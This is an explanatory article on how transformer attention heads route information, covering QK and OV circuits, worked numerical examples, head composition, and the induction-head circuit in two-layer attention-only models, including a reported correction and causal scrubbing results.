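# Transformer attention as context-sensitive routing of information: what induction heads and in-context learning circuits show

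## How an attention head reads from one position and writes to another

A transformer is a neural network for processing sequences, especially text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and it has since become the standard design for large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its distinctive part is attention, a calculation that lets the network use information from one position in a text while processing another. Earlier translation networks that used attention nearly always combined it with a recurrent network, which processes a text one step at a time, but the transformer removed the recurrence.

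Since 2021, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, have analyzed the individual units that carry out attention, called attention heads. Their best-known discovery is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. The analysis uses only a little linear algebra.

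### From text to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small models analyzed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The same word can be split differently depending on what comes before it. For example, "Ralph" with a space in front can be a single token, but straight after an opening quotation mark it splits into "R" and "alph".

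At every position, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights to make real text more probable. To produce text, a program samples one token from the output, appends it, and runs the model again.

Internally, the model first swaps each token for a vector, its embedding. That vector had 512 numbers in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in a large model. The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each position which every layer reads from and adds to. Layers come in pairs, an attention layer and then an MLP layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one such pair as

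$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the residual-stream vectors of all positions after layer $\ell$. The plus signs matter. No layer overwrites anything, so the final vector at a position is the embedding plus everything that all the layers added there. (A layer can still cancel earlier content by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.) After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix. The result is one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. Since the unembedding is linear, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out, each logit splits into a sum of direct contributions,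 one from each component of the model. All this leaves out a normalisation step before each layer. Most of that step folds into the neighbouring weights, but a rescaling that varies with the input remains.

An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 512 numbers, which the first matrix expanded to 2,048.

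Attention is the only way one position can affect another. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a "zero-layer" model that goes straight from embedding to unembedding. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding MLP layers would not let it use the rest of the sentence, because they too operate only on the current position.

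### One head, step by step

An attention layer contains several *attention heads* working in parallel, eight per layer in the original transformer. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as joining the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, and showed that the calculation is equivalent to each head adding its own vector to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore study one head at a time.

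The head writes its output to a destination position, $i$, and $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position $j$. The head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which stay fixed after training.

1. The head computes a *query* from the destination's vector, $q_i = W_Q x_i$.
2. It computes a *key* at each position it can see, $k_j = W_K x_j$. In a language model it can see the destination and everything before it.
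3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This gives one *score* per position, high where query and key point the same way.
4. The *softmax* function turns the scores into weights: raise $e$ to the power of each score, then divide by the total. The weights are positive and sum to one.
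5. The head computes a *value* at each visible position, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and adds the values up, each multiplied by its weight.
6. It multiplies that sum by $W_O$, which brings it back to the size of the residual stream. The head then adds this *output* to the vector at the destination.

The division in step 3 keeps training stable. If the numbers in a query and a key behave like independent random draws with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal. A mask prevents attention to later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. Without the mask, the model could read off the token it has to predict.

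The weights from step 4, for all destinations together, form a table with one row per destination. This is the *attention pattern*, $A$. The individual queries and keys drop out if one multiplies the matrices together first, and the whole head then fits into two formulas, which Elhage and colleagues write as

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^\top W_{QK}\, x), \qquad h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and with $x$ standing for the vectors of all positions at once. (They leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, which one can absorb into $W_{QK}$.) The sign $\otimes$ joins two operations that act on different sides of $x$. $A$ mixes positions: it takes some of the vector here and some of the vector there, and treats every number within a vector alike. $W_O W_V$ transforms each vector by itself, in the same way at every position. Written out for one destination,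 the formula reads

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The *QK circuit*, $W_{QK}$, determines where the head attends. The *OV circuit*, $W_O W_V$, determines what information the head reads at the attended position and what form that information takes at the destination. Here, "reading" means multiplying a vector by a matrix, and "writing", as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains, means adding a vector to the residual stream.

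In the original transformer, both circuits are 512-by-512 matrices, but each passes information through vectors of only 64 numbers. A head can therefore read from and write to only a small subspace of the residual stream, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes. Heads whose subspaces don't overlap can share the stream without interfering with one another.

### An example with three positions

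This example uses a text of three tokens, a residual stream of four numbers and a head whose queries, keys and values are single numbers, so that $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}} = 1$. The weights are invented to keep the arithmetic easy: $W_Q = (0,0,2,0)$, $W_K = (1,0,0,0)$, $W_V = (4,2,0,0)$, and $W_O$ puts its input into the fourth slot of the stream. The destination is position 3, and its query is 2.

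| Position | Vector in the stream | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.79 | 4 | 3.15 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

The weights come from $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and two terms of $e^0 = 1$, so the total is 9.39 and position 1 gets 7.39/9.39. (The printed weights add up to 1.01 only because of rounding.) The weighted values sum to 3.36, so the output is (0, 0, 0, 3.36). Adding it to the destination gives (0, 0, 1, 3.36), which keeps the 1 that was already there. A later layer at position 3 can now use information that depends mostly on the token at position 1.

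Positions 2 and 3 have the same weight, yet one contributes 0.21 and the other nothing. An attention pattern alone can therefore mislead about how much each position matters, so Elhage and colleagues prefer to plot each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. The same mismatch occurs in trained models. Because the weights must sum to one, a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no key matches well. It often puts it on a default token, whose value vector tends to be small.

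The example is simplified in that each of the four slots has its own role. In a trained model, the individual numbers in the residual stream need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space, and all the matrices to match, would give exactly the same predictions.

### Why the text sets the route

Swapping the first two tokens moves the key that matches the query to position 2. The weights become 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, so the largest weight is still on the same token, and the head still writes 3.36.

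A convolution, the standard operation in image-recognition networks, would not have done so, because it applies a fixed weight to each relative position, whatever the neighbour there contains. A convolution that took the value from two positions back would have read 4 before the exchange and 2 after it. Elhage and colleagues show that convolution is a special case of attention, in which each head always attends to the same relative position. Some trained heads come close to that, such as heads that attend to the previous token almost regardless of what it is. But in general a head computes its pattern $A$ afresh from the vectors in the stream for each text.

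An attention layer can also connect any two positions in a text directly, whereas convolutions need several layers to connect distant ones, as Vaswani and colleagues point out. Convolutions that span five neighbouring tokens would need roughly 200 layers to connect the ends of a 1,000-token text, or about five if the gaps between the tokens they combine grow from layer to layer. But the number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the text's length, and a weighted average blurs the positions it combines, which is one reason for having several heads.

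Researchers describe attention as routing in this sense. Barez and colleagues say that attention modules mainly "route, aggregate, and compose information across token positions", while MLP layers mostly transform it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) likens a key to an address and a query to a pointer. When the two match, the OV circuit brings over the information stored at that address. Elhage and colleagues make the idea more exact with a thought experiment. Suppose we run an attention-only model on a text, record all its attention patterns, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, setting aside normalisation. The text determines how information moves between positions, but the matrices that transform that information are fixed.

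An attention head determines where to attend separately from what to write, which can cause errors. Suppose one head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes an attended "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit doesn't take into account whether the current token is "in" or "at", so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found that such errors were very common in the weights of their one-layer models.

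The QK circuit is also easier to inspect than the OV circuit, because anyone can plot the attention pattern it produces. The value vector is a dense list of numbers that need not correspond to anything a person can name, and *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque half of attention for that reason.

Elhage and colleagues draw a general claim from the separation of the two circuits: "The fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." On this account, a head reads information from one token's residual stream and writes it to another's. Much later work starts from the same premise. For example, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) limits its search to attention heads because transformers use them to move information between positions. There are objections to the word "moving", but they don't affect the formulas.

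The head in the example would give the same output for any order of the first two tokens, but a real model needs to know the order. Vaswani and colleagues add a vector that encodes position to each embedding. Many newer models instead use rotary encoding, which makes the comparison of query and key depend on the relative distance between their positions but adds no position information to the residual stream. Later layers therefore can't read a token's position number from the stream, which rules out one way of building an induction head.

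### Measuring in-context learning, and intervening on a model

*In-context learning* is a model's improvement at prediction, or at a task, from the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), made the idea widely known. Its prompts gave the model worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case. Researchers have measured in-context learning in two ways, and much of the later disagreement depends on which they used.

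*Few-shot accuracy* is the share of correct answers a model gives when the prompt includes a few worked examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) use ten examples followed by a query whose answer the prompt does not supply.

The *token-loss difference* measures in-context learning without a task. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better, and it usually falls as a text goes on and the model has more context. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) took the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Yin and Steinhardt, who named the measure, reverse the subtraction so that a higher number means more in-context learning. In their version, an average loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at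 the 500th gives a token-loss difference of 0.4. Olsson and colleagues say they picked the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. A bigger drawback, which they also mention, is that a single number for all text can't isolate any particular behaviour. A model could score well by repeating names from earlier in an article and still be poor at picking up a new task, so it is unsafe to substitute this measure for one of task learning, or the reverse.

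Tasks can also be divided into *extractive* ones, where the exact tokens of the answer appear in the prompt, and *abstractive* ones, where they don't and the model has to supply them from what it learned in training. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) defines the terms this way, so turning "silver" into "Silver" counts as abstractive because the capitalised token doesn't appear in the prompt. The paper reports that removing MLP layers hurt performance on abstractive tasks, while extractive performance held up even with a large proportion of them removed. This fits the division of labour between attention and MLP layers, at least in the fairly small models tested. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) sorts its tasks by the same distinction.

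Researchers can test whether a component matters by *ablation*, which means removing its output, or replacing it with an average, and measuring how the model's performance changes. Setting the output to zero is cruder because it can give later layers vectors unlike any they received in training, and those unfamiliar vectors may cause some of the drop in performance. Yin and Steinhardt therefore replace a head's output with its average over their set of tasks.

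*Activation patching* copies an internal vector from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another, to see what the vector carries. Todd and colleagues average a head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task correctly, such as pairing words with their opposites. They then run the model on a prompt with shuffled answers, replace that head's output with the average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. A large rise is evidence that the head's output carries information about the task. A variant called path patching lets the swapped vector reach only the queries, keys or values of one chosen later head, which helps show whether the vector changes where that head attends or what it writes.

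Heads are large units, so for closer work researchers use *features*, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that often have a readable meaning, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Single neurons make poor units because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers instead use a sparse decomposition, which rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Barez and colleagues say that a feature should have a readable label and that changing its strength should also change the model's behaviour in the matching way. They warn that even when a direction passes this test, the model may also represent the concept in other forms.

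## The induction circuit, read from the weights of a two-layer model

Separating attention heads into QK and OV circuits is most useful in a model made only of attention layers. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained transformers with no MLP layers and with zero, one or two attention layers, then tried to explain each model's predictions from its weights. Most of the models had 12 heads per layer, used queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each, and could process up to 2,048 tokens at a time. Induction heads appeared in the two-layer models but not in the one-layer models, and later proofs help explain why one layer is not enough. The one-layer models still copied from their context, but by a cruder method.

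### What one layer can do

The zero-layer model, which goes straight from embedding to unembedding, is a single table, $W_U W_E$, with one number for every pair of tokens. After training, this table approximates bigram statistics, meaning how likely each token is to follow another. The same product appears in the equations of every larger transformer because the embedding stays in the residual stream until the end. In larger models, it tends to cover pairs that general grammar rules would not predict, such as a first name and a surname.

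In a one-layer model, the final vector at each position is the embedding plus the outputs of the heads. Since the unembedding is linear, the logits split in the same way:

$$\text{logits} = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E)\,t + \sum_h \left(A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right) t$$

Here $t$ is the text's tokens, each written as a one-hot vector, $W_{OV}$ is $W_O W_V$, and $\mathrm{Id}$ means that nothing moves between positions. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion because each term follows one path from the input tokens to the logits. The attention scores also expand, to $t^\top W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E\, t$.

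Each head therefore reduces to two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the attention score between any destination token and any source token. The OV table shows how much attending to a given source token changes the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

Together, the two tables give patterns of three tokens: a source earlier in the text, the destination, and the token whose probability changes. Elhage and colleagues call such a pattern a *skip-trigram*, because the source can be any distance back. Examples are "Keep … in mind" and "Israel … K" followed by "nes", which together with "K" begins "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

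That some of these patterns bring errors with them, such as "keep … in bay", follows from the way a head factors them. If the source is $a$, the destination $b$ and the next token $c$, the head changes the logit of $c$ by

$$A(b,a) \times OV(a,c)$$

No factor contains both $b$ and $c$. As an invented example, suppose "in" gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 and "at" gives it 0.4, while an attended "keep" adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay". The head then adds 2.0 for "in mind" and 1.2 for "at bay", but it also adds 1.5 for "in bay" and 1.6 for "at mind". Whatever the numbers, the product of the amounts added for the two correct completions equals the product for the two incorrect ones, here 2.4, so a head can't raise both correct completions and leave both incorrect ones unchanged.

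Two heads can. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes small one-layer models trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams with a shared source came up more often than chance. When there were more of these than heads, the models spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. The July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) works out the method for a model with two heads. Take the patterns "0 … 1" followed by 4 and "0 … 2" followed by 5:

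- One head always attends to the current token. At 1 it raises the logit of 4, and at 2 it raises the logit of 5, whether or not a 0 came earlier.
- The other head attends to the 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of what the first head wrote.

With a 0 in the text, the first head's prediction stands. Without one, the two outputs cancel. This handles a large number of such skip-trigrams with no excess loss, so the "keep … in bay" error is a limit on a single head and not on one-layer models as such. (Trained models don't divide the labour this cleanly. Each head takes some of the skip-trigrams.)

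The cancelling trick works because attention weights sum to one, so attending to the 0 reduces attention to the current token. A list of skip-trigrams omits this competition. For example, in a text of ten tokens where one source token scores 4 and the rest score 0, that token gets a weight of 0.86. If one of the other nine is replaced by a token that scores 7, the first token's weight falls to 0.05, and the skip-trigram's effect nearly disappears although none of its three tokens has changed. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the source tokens, but they still describe the one-layer model as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams. That description is too strong as a literal mathematical claim. It may still be a good approximation, but that depends on how often tokens in real text draw attention away from one another, which can't be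 determined from the weights alone.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* compares understanding the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. The procedure is no longer a mystery, but there are billions of entries to read, and the paper doesn't claim that anyone could hold them all in their head.

### Most heads copy

The most common behaviour in those tables is copying. When a head attends to a token, the OV circuit raises the probability of that same token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. The QK circuit limits this copying to positions where the token could plausibly come next. Some heads can also copy a word that the tokenizer splits differently depending on whether a space precedes it. Without the space, "Ralph" is split into "R" and "alph", so at "R" these heads attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the probability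 of "alph".

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to measure copying without reading the billions of entries in a head's OV table, $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens $v$ that the table only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. The combination might be as broad as all plural words or as narrow as the different capitalizations of one word. A copying head should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has equal numbers of positive and negative ones and many that are complex.

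By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what the researchers found by inspecting the weights by eye. The calculation takes little compute because the products $PQ$ and $QP$ of two matrices $P$ and $Q$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. One can therefore reorder the factors of a 50,000-by-50,000 table that passes through a 64-number bottleneck, and get its nonzero eigenvalues from a 64-by-64 matrix.

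Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

where columns are attended tokens and rows are the logits they change. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. What does hold in general is that the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 3, and the diagonal contains each token's effect on itself. Mostly positive eigenvalues therefore mean copying on average. Elhage and colleagues tried other measures, such as how often a token raises its own probability more than any other token's, and these pointed the same way, but they did not think that any of them fully captured what copying is. In somewhat larger models they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words,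 which is copying in some sense but not of tokens.

### Three ways for heads to combine

A second layer would add little if its heads worked like those in the first. It would simply supply more skip-trigrams. But second-layer heads read a residual stream to which the first layer has already written, and *Formalizing composition* sorts the consequences by where the earlier output enters the later head. *Formalizing composition* gives the standard names:

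- *Q-composition*: an earlier head's output changes the later head's queries.
- *K-composition*: an earlier head's output changes the later head's keys.
- *V-composition*: an earlier head's output changes the later head's values.

To see the first two in the equations, write the vector at position $i$ as $x_i = e_i + p_i$, where $e_i$ is the embedding and $p_i$ is everything the first-layer heads added. A second-layer head's score between destination $i$ and source $j$ then has four parts:

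$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j$$

The term with $e_i$ and $e_j$ compares two tokens, as a one-layer model does. The term with $p_i$ and $e_j$ comes from Q-composition, the term with $e_i$ and $p_j$ from K-composition, and the term with $p_i$ and $p_j$ from both. Since $p_j$ can contain information from other positions, a head can now attend to a token because of the tokens near it.

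V-composition changes the information the later head moves but not its attention pattern. If head 1 moves information from position $k$ to position $j$, and head 2 moves it from $j$ to $i$, the pair acts like one additional head with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV circuit $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Two previous-token heads in a row would fetch information from two tokens back, which may be why they often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back. A two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has 144 such pairs. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to virtual heads, because the earlier head's output affects the later head's attention pattern through the softmax.

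To find out which kinds a trained model uses, the researchers multiplied the relevant matrices and measured the size of the product. For K-composition the measure was

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries. It is large when the later head's keys read from the directions that the earlier head writes to. From each value they subtracted what random matrices of the same shapes would give.

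In the model they studied most closely, this seemed to leave only K-composition between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. The first-layer head was a *previous-token head*, which attended mainly to the previous token, with smaller weights on the current token and the token two positions back. The second-layer heads connected to it were the induction heads.

### The mechanism, step by step

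In the text A B C A, the model is at the last A and has to predict the next token. B followed the first A, so B is a good guess.

Suppose the residual stream at each position has two separate parts. One holds the token at that position, and the other starts empty. The vocabulary has only three tokens, so each part needs three numbers, with A as (1, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0) and C as (0, 0, 1). All the weights in this example are invented.

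1. *The previous-token head runs in the first layer.* At each position it attends one token back and copies what it finds into the empty part. At B it writes (1, 0, 0), which records that the token before was A.
2. *The induction head computes a query at the last A.* The query comes from the part that holds the current token, so it represents A.
3. *The same head computes its keys.* These come from the part that the previous-token head filled in, which is K-composition. The key at B therefore represents A too.
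4. *Query and key match at B.* The head gives a match a score of 6 and everything else 0.
5. *The head copies.* The OV circuit reads the token part at B and raises the logit of B at the destination.

| Position | Token | Token part | Previous-token part | Score from position 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.993 |
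| 3 | C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.002 |

The match contributes $e^6 \approx 403.4$ and the other three positions contribute 1 each, so B gets a weight of 403.4/406.4, or about 0.99. If the OV circuit adds 5 to the logit of a fully attended token, it adds 4.96 to B, 0.02 to A and 0.01 to C. Starting from equal logits, the probability of B rises from 1/3 to 0.99.

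The head's prediction depends on where its keys come from. If the head made its keys from the token part instead, the query A would match at positions 1 and 4, each would get a weight of almost one half, and the head would predict another A. Elhage and colleagues describe the trick as computing the key from tokens shifted one back, so the query still matches its own token, but the match occurs one position later. In their notation, this is a term $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$ in the QK circuit. $\mathrm{Id}$ means that nothing moves on the query side, $A^{h_{-1}}$ means that the key side receives information from one token back, and $W$ gives a high value when the two tokens are the same.

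A score of 6 is enough in a text of four tokens but not in a long one. At the end of a 2,048-token text, if only one token matches and the other 2,047 positions score 0, the matching token would get a weight of only 0.16. To reach 0.99, it needs a score of about 12.

The researchers demonstrated the heads on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, whose names are useful because they recur and split into several tokens. "Dursley" can become "D", "urs" and "ley". At a second "urs", an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and outputs almost nothing.

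Skip-trigrams can also copy "ley" after "urs", but only if training has put that connection into the weights. The induction head doesn't need a stored connection for each pair, because its weights encode only that tokens match themselves, and it takes the pair from the text. It can therefore complete a name that never occurred in the training data.

### Checks on the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues tested this claim by drawing tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary, repeating the whole sequence so that it appeared three times, and plotting the attention of the heads involved in K-composition. On the repeats, these heads attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current one. Memorized skip-trigrams would fail here, because knowing which tokens usually go together doesn't help with random sequences. The test shows that the heads can carry out induction, but not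 whether they also do other things on ordinary text.

As a second check, the researchers went back to the weights. If the account is right, an induction head's OV table should copy, and the K-composition part of its QK table should match tokens with themselves, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. When the researchers plotted every head by how positive its eigenvalues were in the two circuits, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are positive. They had picked out these heads for their large K-composition, but they argued that the result wasn't circular because a matrix's size doesn't determine the sign of its eigenvalues. A matrix and its negative have the same norm, and a head with the negative matrix would avoid matching tokens.

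They also needed to justify ignoring the virtual heads. Each of the 144 might be negligible and the whole set still matter. One can't switch off a virtual head directly, since it exists only as a term in the expanded equations, so they devised a way to remove all such terms together:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path from embedding to unembedding now reaches the logits. Record the loss.
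3. Run it again with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in step 2. Those outputs came from heads that read nothing but embeddings, so the logits now include every head acting alone and no pairs. Record the loss, and save the new outputs.
4. Run it once more with the outputs saved in step 3, which brings in the pairs.

The drop in loss from each run to the next measures what the added terms contribute. The pairs contributed little, which supports the decision to treat V-composition as minor in this model. Of the heads acting alone, those in the second layer mattered more than those in the first. The test does not measure Q- and K-composition, because the fixed patterns preserve their effects in every run. Elhage and colleagues thought virtual heads might well matter more in larger models.

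### The correction

After publication, the researchers found a bug in the software they had written to speed up these matrix calculations. Olah, who co-wrote the paper, explained in a later discussion that the bug affected the Frobenius norms and led them to misunderstand the induction heads in the two-layer model.

The mistake is related to the shortcut for eigenvalues. Reordering a product from $PQ$ to $QP$ preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the norm. For example, if $P$ is the column $(1, 0)^\top$ and $Q$ is the row $(0, 1)$, then $PQ$ is a 2-by-2 matrix with a single 1 in its top right corner, which has norm 1, while $QP$ is the number 0. The library applied a reordering of this kind when computing norms. For K-composition, it roughly measured how much the later head's query draws on the directions the earlier head had copied from. An induction head should score highly on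 this measure because it has to match the current token against a copied one. The measure largely missed other kinds of composition.

Only one diagram was wrong, but it supported the claim that the model used a single kind of composition with a single head. The corrected diagram shows that K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit is therefore more complicated than one previous-token head feeding the induction heads, with everything else separate. The eigenvalue check still holds, because the faulty measure was also a norm and so couldn't have selected heads by the sign of their eigenvalues.

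*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* shows roughly how much the simple account of the induction circuit leaves out. It studies another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. Causal scrubbing feeds an unrelated text into every part of the calculation that should not matter under a given hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict just as well as before.

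After tokens where induction tends to help, the loss was 0.160 in the intact model and 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text instead. The researchers scored each hypothesis by the percentage of this 0.053 gap it restored. The simple hypothesis, that queries and values depend only on the embeddings and keys only on the previous token as copied by the previous-token head, restored 35%. The researchers then loosened this hypothesis step by step.

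| What the induction heads may use from the real text | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the real attention patterns of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

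The simple account fell short most in the queries, which it assumes represent only the current token. In this model, they also drew on the tokens just before it, which would let a head respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as in X A B … X A. Three first-layer heads also tended to attend to every copy of the current token, which changed how the stream represented it. A more specific hypothesis, which treats those three heads as if they always attended only to the current token, restored 86%, nearly as much as using their real patterns.

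The 35% doesn't refute the mechanism. Scrubbing only the keys, which tests the central step of shifting by one token, restored 79%. Elhage and colleagues would not have expected a perfect result either, since they call K-composition with a previous-token head the minimal way to make an induction head, and mention other two-layer models in which a first-layer head attends further back so that later heads can match on more tokens. When the scrubbing researchers asked some of the researchers who wrote the induction-heads papers to guess the figure, their guesses were in the right range. But the five steps above don't fully describe a trained head, because about half of the gap in loss remained when queries were made only from the current token's embedding.

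### Other ways to build the same behaviour

Models that add position vectors to their embeddings can do induction without shifting the keys. At the second A, a first-layer head can attend to the first A and copy its position information from the residual stream. A later head uses that information to form a query for the position just after the first A, and attends there. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head changes the query, not the keys. If the position vectors consist of sine waves, moving one position along the text amounts to a rotation, which the model can do with a simple matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues note that this method works only in models that keep position information in the residual stream. Their own models couldn't use it, because they added position information only when computing queries and keys.

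Q- and K-composition can also work together. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) applies the same kind of weight analysis to masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides. An induction head in such a model works at the blank, where a query made from the current token would be useless because that token is only a mask symbol. A first-layer head therefore brings the neighbouring token into both the query at the blank and the key at the source. The query and key match when both positions have the same neighbour. Some heads do this with the previous token and others with the next.

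In all the induction heads selected from six models, the component of the attention score in which the first-layer head supplied both query and key was between 2.7 and 8.3, while every other component was below 2.4. As in the 2021 models, the OV circuit then raised the logit of the attended token.

### Why the method doesn't carry over to large models

The analysis of the two-layer model explains every step from the input tokens to the predicted probabilities. It identifies what each matrix does, and it predicted how the model would behave on random tokens, which the model had not been trained to handle. Few other findings about language models are this complete. But the models contain no MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues call a major weakness of the work.

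MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer, prevent a full path expansion. The logits of an attention-only model split into a sum of paths because every step is linear once the attention patterns are fixed. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons, so the effect of several heads writing to it is no longer the sum of their separate effects. One can still trace paths up to a neuron, or from a neuron in the last layer to the logits, but not through a neuron. Since many heads read the output of MLP layers, the share of a large model that this method can explain is smaller than the third that isn't MLP.

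Circuits are harder to read from the weights of deeper models, even without MLP layers. With 12 heads per layer, two layers give 144 pairs of heads that might compose. GPT-3's 96 layers would give over 650,000 pairs at the same 12 heads per layer, not counting chains of three or more heads. The normalization step before each layer also makes paths through different layers hard to compare, because its rescaling varies with the text.

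Studying heads one at a time may not be the right approach either. The toy models with shared sources already spread one pattern over several heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on artificial sequences whose correct calculation is known in advance and consists of several independent parts. The task fixes only the heads' total contribution to each part, so one head may handle a part alone, several may share it, or one may contribute to several parts. A tool in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, accordingly gives each feature its own weighted mixture of several heads' patterns. In large models, the QK circuit also becomes hard to interpret in terms of tokens, because by the later layers the residual stream holds much more than tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*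 (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) instead explains attention patterns through pairs of features.

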